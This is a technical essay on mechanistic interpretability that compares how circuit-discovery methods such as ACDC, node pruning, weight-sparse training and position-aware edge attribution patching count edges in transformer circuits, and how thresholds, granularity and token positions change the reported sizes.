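Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at the level of individual neurons on their two compiled transformers, one that reverses a list and one that reports, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. When activations on removed edges were replaced with zeros, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly at every positive threshold, so the edge count didn't depend on the threshold. This is probably because connections outside the program carry exact zeros, so removing them changes nothing. Training doesn't usually produce such a clean gap between the edges that matter and the rest, so this result is weak evidence about neuron-level search in a language model.

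*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* searches over nodes rather than edges in GPT-2 small. It attaches a trainable mask to each attention block, MLP, head and neuron. The model processes a clean and a corrupted prompt in parallel, and each mask sets how much of its node's output comes from each prompt. Training penalises both active masks and KL divergence from the full model. Afterwards each mask is set to 1 or 0, and switching off an MLP also switches off its neurons. The masks add 55,465 parameters, about one per node, whereas masking the edges of the neuron graph would take 633 million.

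The resulting circuits make it possible to count the same MLPs at two levels. The first two columns of numbers in the next table come from the published results, and the other three are calculated from them.

| Task | MLPs kept | Neurons kept in them | Edges between these MLPs | Weighted edges | Edges between these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 12 | 24,564 | 66 | 44.2 | 276,437,672 |
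| Greater-Than | 5 | 4,570 | 10 | 3.4 | 8,189,787 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3 | 1,333 | 3 | 0.8 | 264,736 |

(In the third task, the model has to follow a name such as Evan with "he" and not "she". For IOI, the paper's summary table gives 12,300 active neurons, but its layer-by-layer figures add up to 24,564 and the 12,300 are the neurons removed.)

IOI has 6.6 times as many edges between MLPs as Greater-Than, but 34 times as many between neurons. The ratio of IOI's count to the pronoun task's rises from 22 to more than a thousand. Splitting the nodes multiplied the three counts by different factors because IOI keeps two thirds of the neurons in its MLPs, while Greater-Than keeps 30% and the pronoun task 14%. The ranking of the tasks stayed the same here, but a split can change it.

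These neuron-edge counts include every possible edge between the kept neurons, so they are upper limits, and the number actually needed could be far lower. The paper acknowledges that its masks show which nodes matter but not which of them exchange information. The neuron counts also depend on the penalties. The published settings penalize MLP hidden neurons with a weight of 5.0 and whole MLPs with a weight of 0.1, which favors keeping an MLP but removing many of its neurons. The three circuits also differ in how closely they match the model, with a KL divergence of 0.006 for Greater-Than, 0.49 for pronouns and 0.61 for IOI. On IOI, Edge Pruning keeps about twice as many heads but reaches a KL divergence of 0.36, so part of the reduction in nodes came with a worse match.

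A later conference version, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, makes more careful claims about the method. Its abstract reports a memory saving of at least three times, compared with five to ten times in the 2025 version. It also reports improvements of 33.34% for MLPs and 59.8% for neurons in the least favourable setting, apparently meaning that the method removes that many more than earlier methods do.

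### Weighting an edge by the neurons behind it

The weighted column in the table is one way to put circuits with and without split nodes on a single scale. It keeps the coarse edges but counts each one only in proportion to the share of the sender's neurons that the circuit retains:

$$W = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{n_u}{N_u},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of neurons in component $u$ and $n_u$ is the number kept. An edge from an intact component counts as 1. In the Greater-Than circuit, the first MLP keeps 1,184 of its 3,072 neurons, so each of its four edges to later MLPs counts as 0.39.

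This avoids the jump into the millions and reflects partial pruning of a component, which an ordinary coarse count ignores. But it doesn't account for how many neurons the receiver keeps. Multiplying by the receiver's share as well would fix that, but for MLPs the result is the number of edges between kept neurons divided by $3{,}072^2$, so it adds no information to the neuron-edge count. The results are 29.3 for IOI, 0.87 for Greater-Than and 0.03 for pronouns. Also, neither version is the length of a list of edges, as an ordinary edge count is. The pronoun circuit has a weighted count below one, even though three of its MLPs are still connected to each other.

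### When the weights are sparse but the edges are not

Individual weights are an even finer unit than neurons, and pruning them can leave the coarse graph untouched. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, compared several kinds of pruning on GPT-2 small. They divided heads into query, key, value and output nodes, and they replaced whatever they removed with zeros. For IOI they report these results:

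| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights only | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Pruning edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% |
| Pruning both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% |

Pruning only the weights removed more than 98% of them but no edges. The surviving weights were spread so widely that 93.6% of the nodes kept at least some, and a component with even a few weights left keeps all its connections. In a merged count, this circuit would look the same as the complete model. Judging the edge-only circuit by its weights would be just as misleading, since it keeps them all.

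The method that prunes both, called DiscoGP, learns a mask for every weight and another for every edge. By calculation, its IOI circuit has around 670 edges and 1.5 million weights. So a researcher can describe one circuit, found in one run, with either number. (ACDC's accuracy is close to guessing, but Yu and colleagues tested with zeros a circuit that ACDC had found by patching with corrupted values, so the comparison is harsh on it.)

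They also measured how much the circuits overlap in six pairs of grammatical agreement tasks. The circuits in each pair shared between 15% and 21% of their edges but only about 1% to 6% of their weights. They suggest that edges direct the computation while weights store the information specific to a task. The exact weight figures are somewhat uncertain, because the counts and percentages listed for three of the tasks can't all be right. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that two circuits can look related in the coarse graph but have very little in common inside their components.

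### Counting one weight as one edge

All of this work starts from models in which nearly every weight is non-zero, so every neuron has some connection to every later one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains.

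At the finest granularity the architecture allows, a node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream (one of the numbers that make up the vector at a position). An edge is one non-zero weight, so a model can't have more edges than weights. The smallest MLP circuit reads one channel, passes it through one neuron and writes to one channel, which makes three nodes and two edges. Moving information along the stream from one layer to another adds no edges to this count, whereas in the neuron graph of GPT-2 small each combination of sender and receiver adds one.

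Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% for the right continuation. They replaced each node outside the set with its average activation over the training data. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar training loss.

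The factor of 16 may overstate the difference. The search removes nodes, and the edge count then includes every non-zero weight between the nodes that remain. In a dense model, nearly all of those weights are non-zero, so they are counted whether or not the circuit needs them, while in a sparse model most are already zero. A search that removed edges directly might therefore shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones. Gao and colleagues say that they would prefer to prune edges but chose nodes because the computation is simpler. They also rescale the final logits of each pruned model before measuring its loss, which helps small circuits reach the target.

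The individual circuits are tiny. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so at the last token it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Together, the two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

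The circuit for closing a nested list has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but an automatic search had not returned a circuit that small. Gao and colleagues reached it by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them. In the remaining circuit, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The four edges still capture something real, because they correctly predict a failure of the whole model. Since the circuit takes an average, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the model does fail to close long nested lists properly.

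Sparse training also gives the clearest case where the two questions from the start of this section have opposite answers. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without changing the number of non-zero weights, there were more nodes and many more possible connections, but the circuits got smaller and the model's predictions improved. With more neurons and fewer non-zero weights for each, there was less pressure for one neuron to serve several purposes.

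Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In these models, at least, a single weight seems to be a sensible unit to count. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. The same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so adding up edge counts across tasks would count some weights more than once.

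### Neuron circuits in an ordinary large model

Ordinary dense models can also have small neuron circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs. The task was subject–verb agreement: after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all other MLP neurons to their average. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. (They count a neuron separately at each token position.)

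Circuit size depends on where the MLP is divided. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when they used the MLP's output coordinates as nodes than when they used its neurons, even though each MLP has only 4,096 output coordinates, fewer than its neurons. They suggest this is because each neuron applies its own non-linear function, which favors keeping separate pieces of information in separate neurons. The output coordinates have no such function, so one piece of information can be spread across all of them. Learned features can also serve as nodes. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes these features as typically combining very many neurons, and on this task they gave circuits about as small as the neurons did.

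The results for edges are less encouraging. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have at most about 500,000 edges between them, and ranked the edges by estimated strength. They needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. (They call this 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of 500,000.) That is many more than the 19,900 edges possible among 200 neurons.

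The two results are compatible. As described, the test removes a neuron only once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and removing edges before that point has no effect. The faithfulness score therefore measures a set of neurons with their connections intact, and 100,000 is the number of top-ranked edges needed to keep a good set of neurons. The smallest set of edges that can do the task could be much smaller.

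Even a small set of neurons has many possible connections. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with high scores in the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. These neurons form up to 32,896 pairs, about as many as the edges in the whole head-level graph of GPT-2 small. They call such circuits still too large for a person to interpret easily, so they picked 23 neurons with informative descriptions and grouped them by meaning into six larger nodes, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Six nodes have only 15 possible connections between them. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six.

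## What happens to the count when each token position gets its own edges

In the graphs so far, one edge stands for the same connection at every token of the prompt. If a Greater-Than circuit includes the edge from the layer 8 MLP to the layer 9 MLP, the layer 9 MLP receives the layer 8 MLP's current output at all twelve tokens of "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Removing the edge corrupts the connection at all twelve. A researcher who thinks the edge matters only at the last token, where the model predicts the second year, can't represent that in a position-free graph.

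In a position-free graph, an edge from a head to a later MLP also doesn't show which tokens the head took information from. Researchers who found circuits by hand recorded this, usually by drawing a link between two positions when a head at one attended strongly to the other. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this method doesn't scale, invites human bias and may not identify causal connections, since strong attention doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. They instead give every component a separate copy at each token position and score all the resulting edges automatically.

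### The total for a prompt of T tokens

All 32,491 edges in the split-head graph of GPT-2 small join components at the same position, so a prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ copies of each. The position-resolved graph also needs edges that cross positions. Haklay and colleagues place these inside the heads. Each head has one node per token, and three edges (query, key and value) connect the node at position $t$ with the same head's node at every position $t' \le t$. There are $T(T+1)/2$ such pairs of positions, and 144 heads contribute $3 \times 144 = 432$ edges to each pair. The total is therefore

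$$E(T) = 32{,}491\,T + 432\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

This formula and the numbers in the next table are calculated from their description. For a single token, the formula gives 32,923 edges, the total that includes three links inside each head. The number of these links is the only part of the count that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

| Tokens | Edges within positions | Attention edges | Total |
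|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,491 | 432 | 32,923 |
| 12 | 389,892 | 33,696 | 423,588 |
| 16 | 519,856 | 58,752 | 578,608 |
| 150 | 4,873,650 | 4,892,400 | 9,766,050 |
| 1,024 | 33,270,784 | 226,713,600 | 259,984,384 |

Attention edges outnumber all other edges once the prompt reaches 150 tokens. This count of attention edges includes pairs with $t' = t$; if we count those as edges within a position instead, the threshold is 154 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the longest prompt GPT-2 small accepts, attention edges make up 87% of the graph.

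There are roughly $1.5\,H^2L^2$ edges within positions per token and roughly $1.5\,HL\,T$ attention edges per token, so the two counts cross when $T$ is about $HL$, the number of heads in the model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which puts its crossing point near 144 tokens. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), and the exact calculation puts its crossing point at 1,037 tokens.

Some researchers leave out attention edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 23 edges in a small transformer with two attention blocks, excluding edges between sequence positions. If each block counts as one head, a sequence of 100 tokens would have 2,300 edges within positions and 30,300 attention edges.

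### Checking the formula against published sizes

Haklay and colleagues report the average number of edges for each model and task. Because prompts vary in length, the best way to check each total is to calculate the average prompt length that would produce it. IOI appears twice because they separate prompts that mention the right answer first ("Mary and John ... John") from those that mention it second ("John and Mary ... John"). Winobias, described below, is a test of gender bias.

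| Model and task | Published average | Length that fits the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI, answer first | 593,474 | 16.4 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI, answer second | 584,783 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI, answer first | 25,746,710 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI, answer second | 25,654,744 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias, first version | 33,769,271 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias, second version | 32,951,978 | 20.3 |

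These lengths are plausible because the IOI prompts printed in the paper have 14 or 15 tokens, and the Winobias example has 21 words and punctuation marks.

The Llama totals also show how to count edges into keys and values, which each group of four heads shares in Llama-3-8B. Counting each of these edges once per head gives 1,592,881 edges per position, which is consistent with the total of 25.7 million and the length of the IOI prompts. Counting each one once per group would give about 806,000 edges per position, and the prompts would need to be twice as long to reach that total.

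The published entry for Greater-Than on GPT-2 small, "423,59.0", is a misprint that also appears in Haklay and colleagues' preprint. The intended number can't be 42,359, because a twelve-token prompt already has 389,892 edges within positions. A digit was probably lost, which would put the intended number between 423,590 and 423,599. The formula gives 423,588 for the task's twelve-token prompts. The difference of 2 to 11 edges remains unexplained, but the match is close enough to rule out some other ways of defining the graph. One query edge per head and position, instead of one for each pair of positions, would give 414,084. Linking every head to all the other heads in its layer would give 794,244.

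### How to score an edge between positions

Haklay and colleagues use ordinary edge attribution patching for edges within a position. This method multiplies the change in the sender's output between the two prompts by the gradient of the score at the receiver. That estimate doesn't apply directly to an edge between positions, because a key or query affects the head's output only through the softmax that sets the attention weights. Their extension, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), first calculates how the head's output would change and then uses a gradient.

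Take a head at position $t$ that reads from position $t'$. Let $q_t$ be its query, $k_{t'}$ and $v_{t'}$ the key and value at the earlier position, $d$ the length of the query and key vectors, and an asterisk the value from the corrupted prompt. The three edges between these positions correspond to three replacements:

- For the value edge, replace $v_{t'}$ with $v^*_{t'}$ and keep all attention weights as they are.
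- For the key edge, replace $k_{t'}$ with $k^*_{t'}$ and recompute the weights.
- For the query edge, replace $q_t$ with $q^*_t$, but only where it meets $k_{t'}$, and recompute the weights.

Each replacement produces an altered head output $z^*$. The score of the edge is then

$$(z^* - z)^\top \nabla_{z} M,$$

where $z$ is the head's normal output at position $t$ and $M$ is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The calculation inside the head is exact. The linear approximation covers only what happens after the head has written its output.

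A little algebra shows what the replacements do. If $a$ is the weight that position $t$ places on $t'$, patching the value edge changes the head's output by $a\,W_O(v^*_{t'} - v_{t'})$, where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Nothing happens if the head pays no attention to $t'$. The key and query edges each change one attention score, by some amount $\delta$. For the key edge $\delta = q_t \cdot (k^*_{t'} - k_{t'})/\sqrt{d}$, and for the query edge $\delta = (q^*_t - q_t) \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d}$. The weight on $t'$ becomes

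$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\delta}},$$

and the output changes by $(a' - a)\,W_O(v_{t'} - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values at the other positions. With $a = 0.8$ and $\delta = -2$, for instance, the weight falls to 0.35 and the head reads more from everywhere else.

When each key gets its own query edge, a circuit can contain several query edges whose effects would disappear when patched together. In a real run, a corrupted query changes all of the head's attention scores at once. If it lowers them all by 2, the attention weights and the head's output stay the same. But patching any one of the query edges alone would change the weights, so that edge could get a large importance score.

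### Building the circuit backwards from the last token

Taking the highest-scoring edges can leave pieces with no connection to the input or output. Haklay and colleagues therefore adapt a greedy procedure from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov:

1. Start with only the logits node at the final token.
2. Among the edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
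3. Repeat for $N$ steps, where $N$ is the desired number of edges.
4. Delete every node that has no path from an embedding, and delete its edges.

Because of the last step, the finished circuit can have fewer than $N$ edges. The first step excludes edges that can't affect the prediction from the search. For example, the MLP in the last layer can affect only the logits at its own position, so its copies at earlier tokens have no effect on the next word. By calculation, about 6% of the 423,588 edges in the Greater-Than graph can't affect the prediction.

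A path between two tokens also needs one more edge than it did in the 32,491-edge graph. In that graph, a head that copies a name to the output needs two edges, one from the embedding to its value input and one from the head to the logits. In the position-resolved graph, the first edge is at the name's token and the second is at the final token, so a value edge has to connect them.

### Cancellation and overestimation

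A position-free search has to combine an edge's effects at all tokens into one score, usually by adding them up. This can hide important edges and promote unimportant ones, as an invented example with three edges shows:

| Edge | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Largest absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Edge A has the two largest effects in the table, but they nearly cancel, so A ranks last by sum. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. Edge B ranks first because its small effects at every token add up, although C has a much larger effect at the one token where it acts. They call this overestimation. A search that scores each position separately would choose A at tokens 1 and 2, then C at token 1, before any copy of B.

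They measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing edge rankings. For cancellation, they compared a ranking that adds up absolute effects with one that first adds signed effects across the tokens of each prompt. For overestimation, they compared the ranking by absolute effects with one that uses only the largest absolute effect in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data. The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that differ between two rankings.

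| Share of edges kept | Cancellation | Its control | Overestimation | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of 32,491 edges is about 325, so cancellation changes roughly 55 of them. Resampling the data would change far fewer, but five out of six top edges stay the same. The comparison doesn't test whether the changed edges make a better circuit.

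I think "error" is slightly too strong a word for either effect when the goal is a position-free circuit. Removing edge A from such a circuit removes it at every token, so the two effects occur together and their sum of 1 is the right first estimate of the damage. The same holds for B, where the sum is 6. The sums mislead when a researcher wants to know what happens at a particular token, or has to count each position's edge separately.

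### Grouping tokens into spans

Scores at separate positions are easy to average when every prompt has the same layout. In Greater-Than, the eighth token always holds the last two digits of the starting year. In most data, the eighth token plays different roles across prompts. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans of consecutive tokens, using a *schema* that lists the spans in order. Their hand-written schema for IOI divides "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into nine spans: "When", "Mary", "and", "John", "went", "to the store,", "John", "gave a drink" and "to".

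The search then uses an abstract graph with one position for each span. An abstract edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the token-level edges it covers, averaged over the prompts. Testing the circuit on a real prompt requires expanding each abstract edge back into all of its token-level edges.

The choice of spans therefore affects both the number of edges in the graph being searched and the number counted in the resulting circuit. The IOI sentence above has 14 tokens and 500,234 edges, while nine spans give 311,859 (both calculated). After the search, each abstract edge expands into token-level edges, and their number depends on the lengths of its spans. An edge between two components at "to the store," becomes four edges, because that span has four tokens, including the comma. A key edge between "to the store," and "gave a drink" becomes $4 \times 3 = 12$. Haklay and colleagues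 report the expanded count, averaged over prompts, so the same abstract circuit counts as larger if the prompts contain longer phrases.

The abstract graph is the full position-resolved graph when each token has its own span, and the position-free graph of 32,923 edges when one span covers the whole prompt. Schemas lie in between, and they bring back some of the problem that separate positions were meant to solve. Scores within a span are added with their signs, so they can cancel, and an edge kept at one token of a span is kept at all of them. One schema in the paper puts "Jason and Crystal" into a single span, so the circuit must have the same edges at both names, although IOI depends on telling them apart.

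Writing schemas by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply them. It drafted three schemas from five prompts each and merged them into one. In some runs it also received a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. To compute the mask, they multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of the performance measure and took the size of the result. They then applied a softmax over the prompt and marked every token whose value was above average.

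The pipeline doesn't always produce the same spans. In three runs without the mask on IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, the model validly divided 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts. On Greater-Than, the unmasked schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the masked and hand-written schemas separated "17" from "32". Only the second pair of digits determines which endings are valid, so separating the pairs lets a circuit keep edges at that token alone.

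A schema also requires its spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which is why the two IOI orders have separate circuits. A schema could cover both orders by putting the two names into one span, but this would mix their signals. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template. A task would then have several edge counts, even if the graph, method and target stay fixed.

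### Circuit size and faithfulness on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They measured faithfulness in two ways. *Soft* faithfulness is the circuit's score on a metric such as logit difference, divided by the full model's score. *Hard* faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same token. The hard measure doesn't reflect how confident the model is, but a circuit can't do well on it by exaggerating the gap between two candidate answers.

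For all four combinations of model and task in the paper's main comparison, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than position-free ones. The paper describes the difference on Greater-Than as orders of magnitude. It plots the results as curves on a logarithmic scale, marked from 32 to 131,072 edges for GPT-2 small and from 2,048 to about 8.4 million for Llama-3-8B, but does not tabulate circuit sizes at fixed levels of faithfulness.

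The schemas made less difference than the step from position-free to position-aware circuits:

| Model and task | How the schemas compared |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | Masked and hand-written about equal; unmasked worse in small circuits and better in large ones |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Automatic schemas close to the hand-written one |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI | Automatic schemas slightly ahead in the main run, with no significant difference across all runs |
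| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Mask improves the automatic schema to about the level of the hand-written one |

Llama-3-8B is missing from Greater-Than because its accuracy on the task is 0%. It splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt that ends in two digits is unfamiliar input.

The Winobias task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model gives the stereotyped wrong answer, here "nurse", and looked for the circuit behind that answer. As they added edges, soft faithfulness first fell sharply and then rose. Near the low point, the circuits often gave the right answer, unlike the full model. The effect was stronger when the graph separated token positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components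 support both answers, so the result depends on which ones enter the circuit first. With a curve of this shape, a search may pass a given level of faithfulness more than once as it adds edges.

### How much of the gap comes from counting copies

Haklay and colleagues plot both kinds of circuit on one axis, so they have to express a position-free circuit in position-resolved edges. They don't state the conversion rule, but they describe a position-free circuit as one that must include the same edges at all positions. The axis for GPT-2 small also extends to 131,072 edges, four times as many as the whole position-free graph contains. Each position-free edge therefore seems to count once per token, so a list of 100 edges for Greater-Than would appear on the chart as at least 1,200.

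The 262-edge reconstruction of the Greater-Than circuit has 235 edges between components and 27 links inside heads. If each of twelve token positions gets its own edges, the 235 edges become 2,820. Each link inside a head becomes 78 attention edges, one for each pair of positions, which adds another 2,106. The total rises to 4,926 edges for the same circuit, with the same intervention and output.

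Many of these copies are also trivial to remove. The clean and corrupted prompts first differ at the eighth token. Since later tokens don't affect what a transformer computes at earlier ones, everything it computes at the first seven tokens is identical on both prompts, and patching an edge there changes nothing. By calculation, 3,031 of the 4,926 edges carry the same value in both runs. A position-aware search can drop these edges without any loss, while a position-free circuit has to keep them. Far less can be removed this way in IOI, because its corrupted prompts change the first name, which is usually the second or third token.

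If we instead compare the lengths of the two lists, each position-free edge counts once, which divides the position-free sizes by 12 on Greater-Than, about 16 on IOI and about 21 on Winobias. On a chart where each step right doubles the edge count, the position-free curves move left by 3.6 to 4.4 steps. If "orders of magnitude" on Greater-Than means a factor of 100, the counting convention accounts for a factor of 12 and leaves a factor of about 8. If the published counts also include every attention edge of the heads in a position-free circuit, the remaining factor is even smaller.

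The rest may come from better choices of edges, since a position-aware search avoids cancellation and overestimation. The ranking differences on IOI suggest this helps, but five sixths of the top edges are unchanged, so I doubt it explains a large factor alone. A run that reports both list length and expanded size for every circuit would separate these contributions.

### Position-aware searches in 2026

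Many researchers still search graphs that do not give each token position its own edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, found that differently shaped circuits for copying rare and common tokens perform the same computation, but they exclude differences between token positions from that conclusion.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest position-aware searches so far. The researchers applied PEAP to five language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five grading tasks, such as rating the grammar of a sentence from 1 to 5. They used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but opposite ratings. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the two prompts. For one task in Google's Gemma-3-27B, five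 edges were enough. The same number of randomly chosen edges recovered almost nothing.

These numbers are tiny compared with the full graph, which would have about 175 million edges for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, on a 100-token prompt. But the test may be easier than the one for circuits in GPT-2 small. Feldhus and colleagues start from a run on the corrupted prompt and restore the highest-scoring edges to their clean activations. If those activations come from a stored clean run, as the description suggests, an edge near the output can carry the finished judgment even if none of the edges that produced it are restored. In the test that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov defined, a kept edge carries only what the circuit itself has computed, so the circuit needs complete paths from the input, and five edges might be far too few.

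Effects can also cancel between prompts. In half of the pairs the clean prompt should get the higher rating, and in the other half the corrupted one should. An edge that carries the rating would therefore have positive effects in one half and negative effects in the other, and their sum would be near zero. Feldhus and colleagues correct for the direction of each pair before adding the scores.

Comparisons between circuits for different tasks drop the token positions again. An edge counts as shared even if one circuit uses it at the first sentence and another at the second, and an edge that appears at ten tokens counts once. The 200 edges in a circuit can thus correspond to fewer than 200 distinct connections between components. On Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks share at least about half of their components. In two of the other models, the circuits overlap less on individual edges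 but still use mostly the same components.

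## How thresholds and edge budgets set the reported number

After choosing a graph, a researcher still has to decide when the search should stop removing edges. Each of the three automated methods has its own setting for this:

| Method | The researcher sets | The run determines |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | The damage allowed per removed edge (τ) | The number of edges and the total damage |
| Edge attribution patching | The number of edges to keep (k) | The total damage |
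| Edge Pruning | A target for the share of edges to remove | The share actually removed and the total damage |

The edge count is therefore an output of ACDC, whereas researchers mostly choose the count themselves when they use edge attribution patching. Edge Pruning falls in between because its target pushes the count in one direction without fixing it.

### ACDC: a limit on the damage per edge

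Conmy and colleagues define the search as a single pass through the graph from output to input. The full model is $G$ and the current circuit is $H$.

1. Start with $H$ equal to the full graph.
2. Take the next node, beginning at the output, and go through the edges that enter it one at a time.
3. Take the edge out of $H$ for a moment, which gives a smaller circuit $H_{\text{new}}$, and run the model with corrupted values on every edge outside it.
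4. Delete the edge for good if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.
5. Stop when every node has had its turn.

The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of model runs equals the number of edges. A second pass at the same threshold could remove more edges, because later deletions can make a kept edge useless. At any positive τ, the algorithm always removes an edge if doing so brings the circuit closer to the model.

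The docstring task has the most complete set of published results for different settings. All of these circuits come from the same four-layer model:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight hand-picked heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067, zeros | 177 | 3.35 | −2.895 |
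| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-specified circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The two runs on KL divergence differ only in τ. Making τ 19 times larger cut the circuit from 258 edges to 34, so a paper that reported a single run could have given either number as the size of the docstring circuit.

ACDC's 34-edge circuit is close to the hand-specified one in size and KL divergence, and Conmy and colleagues describe the two as very similar. But a researcher without a hand-made circuit to compare against would have had no reason to prefer τ = 0.095 to τ = 0.005. Both small circuits also do badly at the task. Their negative logit differences mean that, on average, they give a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. The 258-edge circuit doesn't have this problem, and it includes a supporting head in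 the second layer that the 34-edge circuit lacks.

The two best-known ACDC circuits in GPT-2 small use different metrics and thresholds. For IOI, a run using KL divergence and τ = 0.00398 kept 443 of 32,923 edges. It found two of the heads that lower the correct name's logit, which runs at higher thresholds missed, but it also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. For Greater-Than, a run using probability difference and τ = 0.01585 kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit found by hand. At that threshold, ACDC removed an edge if doing so lowered the probability difference by less than about 1.6 percentage points.

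The counts of 68 and 443 edges differ in task, threshold and threshold unit, so we can't use them to tell which behaviour needs more edges. The thresholds, $10^{-1.8}$ and $10^{-2.4}$, look like points on an evenly spaced logarithmic scale. They probably came from a sweep over many values rather than a judgement about how much damage removing one edge may do.

### The measure, the replacement and the order

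The docstring circuit has 98 edges, which puts it between the 34-edge and 258-edge circuits, but its threshold of 0.067 can't be compared directly with theirs because it is a change in logits, not KL divergence. It allows each removal to lower the odds of the right name against the wrong one by up to 6.5%. Converting it to KL divergence would require knowing how the probabilities of all the other tokens in the vocabulary change.

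Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC's choices agree with the hand-made edge lists, using the area under a curve traced by varying τ. A perfect search scores 1 and random selection about 0.5. On IOI the score fell from 0.869 with KL divergence to 0.589 with logit difference. On Greater-Than it fell from 0.853 to 0.461 with probability difference, so over the whole range of thresholds the search did no better than chance, even though the 68-edge circuit came from this same measure and contains no edge outside the hand-made list. One good threshold doesn't make the measure reliable. (The curve is drawn pessimistically between tested thresholds, which pulls all these scores down somewhat.)

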